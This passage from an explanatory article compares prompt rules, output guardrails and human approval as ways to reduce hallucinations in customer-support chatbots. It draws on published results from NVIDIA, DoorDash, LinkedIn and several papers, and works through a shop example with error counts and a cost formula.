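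None of these three tests measured hallucination. A program can often check a transfer by comparing its amount with a limit, but checking a claim in a chatbot's reply may require combining several sentences of source text, or finding that none support it. The results show that prompts don't prevent every error, but not how many hallucinations a guardrail would remove.

An early test of NVIDIA's toolkit did measure hallucination. NVIDIA's *Evaluate NeMo Guardrails Library Performance* gives results from 2023 and 2024 for questions with a false premise, such as "What is the capital of the moon?" The guardrail checked whether repeated answers agreed, as SelfCheckGPT does. The table shows the share of questions that the model recognised as unanswerable or the guardrail caught:

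| Model | Model alone | Model plus guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 0% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65% | 90% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 60% | 80% |

All three models are obsolete. None of the questions had a correct answer, so the test didn't measure false alarms. NVIDIA also didn't report a run with a prompt rule, and the models might have done better with one than the "model alone" column shows.

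Few experiments seem to test a prompt rule, a guardrail and both together on the same hallucinations. *EduGuard* (2026) comes close, testing a programming tutor that combines course documents, teaching rules and a verifier. Removing only the verifier nearly doubled hallucinations, which means the verifier had been removing almost half of the hallucinations left by the other parts. Having the model check its own answers instead gave worse results than the verifier. A strict threshold minimised hallucinations but rejected too many acceptable answers.

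### Results at DoorDash and LinkedIn

In *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024), DoorDash engineers describe a two-stage guardrail for the chatbot that helps the company's delivery couriers, called Dashers. A cheap check first measures how closely the answer matches passages in the help articles. If the match is too weak, an LLM judge checks whether the answer is grounded, consistent with the conversation and compliant with company policy. The engineers had first tried a more sophisticated guardrail, but it was too slow and expensive.

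DoorDash reports that this guardrail reduced hallucinations by 90% and potentially severe compliance problems by 99%, but its post doesn't include the rate before the change or the method of measurement. The guardrail can also miss errors, because an answer that closely resembles an article never reaches the judge. The similarity check could well pass "Customers may return goods within 60 days" when the policy says 30, because the two sentences are almost identical.

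In January 2026 DoorDash reported another 90% reduction, this time without a new guardrail. The support chatbot sometimes misread data or suggested nonexistent policies because its input contained too many raw logs, according to Warne, Gong and colleagues (2026) in *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale*. The engineers replaced the logs with a short, structured summary of the case. They tested dozens of versions of the summary and the prompts on simulated customers, and could run more than 200 conversations in under five minutes. They say the improvement carried over to real customers but give no figures for live traffic.

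These two results suggest that tidying the model's input can help as much as checking its output. Tidying the input also avoids the delay of running a second model. The results can't be combined into a 99% reduction, because DoorDash measured them at different times and probably in different ways, and the second test used scenarios built from known failures.

LinkedIn also greatly reduced hallucinations by changing how its support chatbot writes answers. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with three simpler chatbots that searched the same help articles. The simpler ones hallucinated in 4.8% to 6.2% of answers, and LinkedIn's in fewer than 0.1%. The team credits constraints that make the model rely more on retrieved articles than on its own memory. The chatbot also gave more complete answers, so it didn't achieve the lower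 rate just by declining to answer.

The test covered only 100 support conversations, each run several times, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers. In a separate test, LinkedIn's automatic grading agreed with human labels 87% of the time, which isn't accurate enough to confirm a rate as low as 0.1%. LinkedIn then ran a two-week trial with real users. The share of questions resolved without human help rose from 33.7% to 42.7%, but the trial didn't measure hallucination.

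Other chatbots hallucinate much more often to begin with. *K-FinHallu* (2026) estimates that 21.9% of 2,265 answers from a working Korean financial chatbot contained a hallucination. Cutting that rate by 90% would still leave hallucinations in about 2% of answers.

### Using both on 10,000 answers

Suppose the shop's chatbot gives 10,000 answers and 800 of them are wrong. A prompt rule cuts this to 500. The shop then adds a guardrail that caught 80% of wrong answers in a test without the rule:

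| Set-up | Wrong answers before the check | Share caught | Wrong answers delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt rule only | 500 | – | 500 |
| Guardrail only | 800 | 80% | 160 |
| Both, with the same recall | 500 | 80% | 100 |
| Both, if the remaining errors are harder | 500 | 60% | 200 |

Multiplying the two reductions gives 800 × 0.625 × 0.2 = 100 errors. This is correct only if the guardrail catches the same share of the errors left after the prompt rule as it did of the original 800.

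A guardrail may catch fewer errors once a prompt rule is in place, because the rule tends to remove the ones that are easiest to detect. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested three commercial systems on questions their documents couldn't answer. Google's Gemini answered 53 of 54 of these, OpenAI's system 12 and CustomGPT.ai 9. The difference came mostly from how readily each system declined, which a prompt rule can influence. But about 2% of each system's answers were wrong even though the search had returned sources. A rule about missing information doesn't help with those errors, and they may also be harder for a guardrail to detect, because the answer resembles its source.

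Suppose the 300 errors that the shop's rule removes are all of the easy kind, and the guardrail would have caught 285 of them. The guardrail catches 640 of the original 800 errors, so it must catch 355 of the other 500, which is 71%. Using both would then leave 145 wrong answers, only 15 fewer than the 160 left by the guardrail alone.

The last row of the table, where 200 errors get through, assumes that the rule removes some errors but makes others harder for the guardrail to detect. The guardrail missed only 160 of the original 800 errors, so if the rule only removed errors, no more than 160 could get through. An instruction to cite the source could make errors harder to detect if the model attached a real but irrelevant passage to a false claim.

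A stronger chatbot model could have the same effect. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-72B checked solutions to maths problems and rejected 68% of the wrong ones from Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also detected a weaker model's errors more easily. Both studies varied the model, not the prompt, so they are only indirect evidence about prompt rules.

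The combination might also leave fewer than the 100 errors that multiplication predicts if the rule mainly stops answers from memory, which a groundedness check can't judge. To find out, the shop can collect wrong answers that the chatbot gives with the rule in place and run the guardrail on them. At 500 errors per 10,000 answers, staff would have to read about 2,000 answers to find 100 errors, which is enough to distinguish a recall of 60% from one of 80%.

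A guardrail's false alarms don't decrease when the chatbot makes fewer errors. On the RAGTruth dataset, the small detector in *HalluGuard* (2025) caught 77.7% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 9.3% of supported ones. If the shop's guardrail wrongly flagged whole answers at that rate, it would block about 880 of the 9,500 error-free answers while stopping 300 to 400 wrong ones.

### Choosing by use

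A guardrail that blocks flagged answers is worth adding when the harm it prevents exceeds the harm it causes:

b × R × H > (1 − b) × F × C + k

Here b, R and F are again the base rate, recall and false positive rate, now measured with the prompt rule in place. H is the cost of delivering a wrong answer, C is the cost of blocking a correct one, and k is the cost of a check.

If 5% of answers are wrong, and the guardrail catches 60% of those but also blocks 9.3% of correct answers, it breaks even when a wrong answer costs about three times as much as a blocked correct one, ignoring the cost of running the check. If only 0.5% of answers are wrong, a wrong answer has to cost about 31 times as much. Suppose a false promise of a refund costs the shop €40 and each blocked correct answer costs €5 in staff time. The wrong answer then costs eight times as much, so the guardrail would pay for itself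 at the higher error rate but not at the lower one. If it blocked only 2% of correct answers, it would pay for itself at both.

A prompt rule alone suits answers that would do little harm if wrong or that the user will check anyway, such as product-name ideas and draft emails. It also suits questions for which the guardrail would have no evidence. If the shop's documents don't mention when the kettle's manufacturer was founded, telling the chatbot to say it doesn't know takes fewer resources than running a detector that can only estimate from the model's uncertainty whether an answer is wrong.

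Refunds, prices and delivery terms justify a guardrail. A wrong answer about them can cost the shop money or lead to a legal claim, and the shop has a document to check the answer against. The shop could run the guardrail only on these subjects, which would spare other customers the delay and the false alarms. It should keep the prompt rule as well, because the rule prevents some errors that the guardrail might miss.

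A person should approve answers when the errors that get past both the prompt rule and the guardrail would still do too much harm. Legal advice is a clear case. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), between 8% and 48% of answers contained a hallucination, depending on the system and the area of law. Even the best system hallucinated in 20% of its answers about the EU's data protection law. A guardrail that caught 80% of these would leave errors in about four of every 100 answers about that law. The hallucinations in the paper were often a single unsupported claim in an otherwise sound answer, which a client could easily overlook.

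Some conversations need a person even when the chatbot's facts are right. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports that a guardrail identified hallucinated content with more than 95% accuracy in a system that directs distressed customers to the right team. The paper still suggests that people may have to review emotionally complicated cases.

Approval only helps if the reviewer can check the answer and is free to reject it. *AURA* (2026) describes AI agents that diagnose faults in recommendation software. A named engineer is responsible for every change that goes live and can dismiss any suggestion. The engineers trusted the findings because they could verify them. Shop staff would likewise need to see the draft answer next to the relevant passage. At one minute each, approving 10,000 answers would take about 167 hours, so the shop would have to limit approval to a few subjects, such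 as whether a damaged kettle is safe to use.
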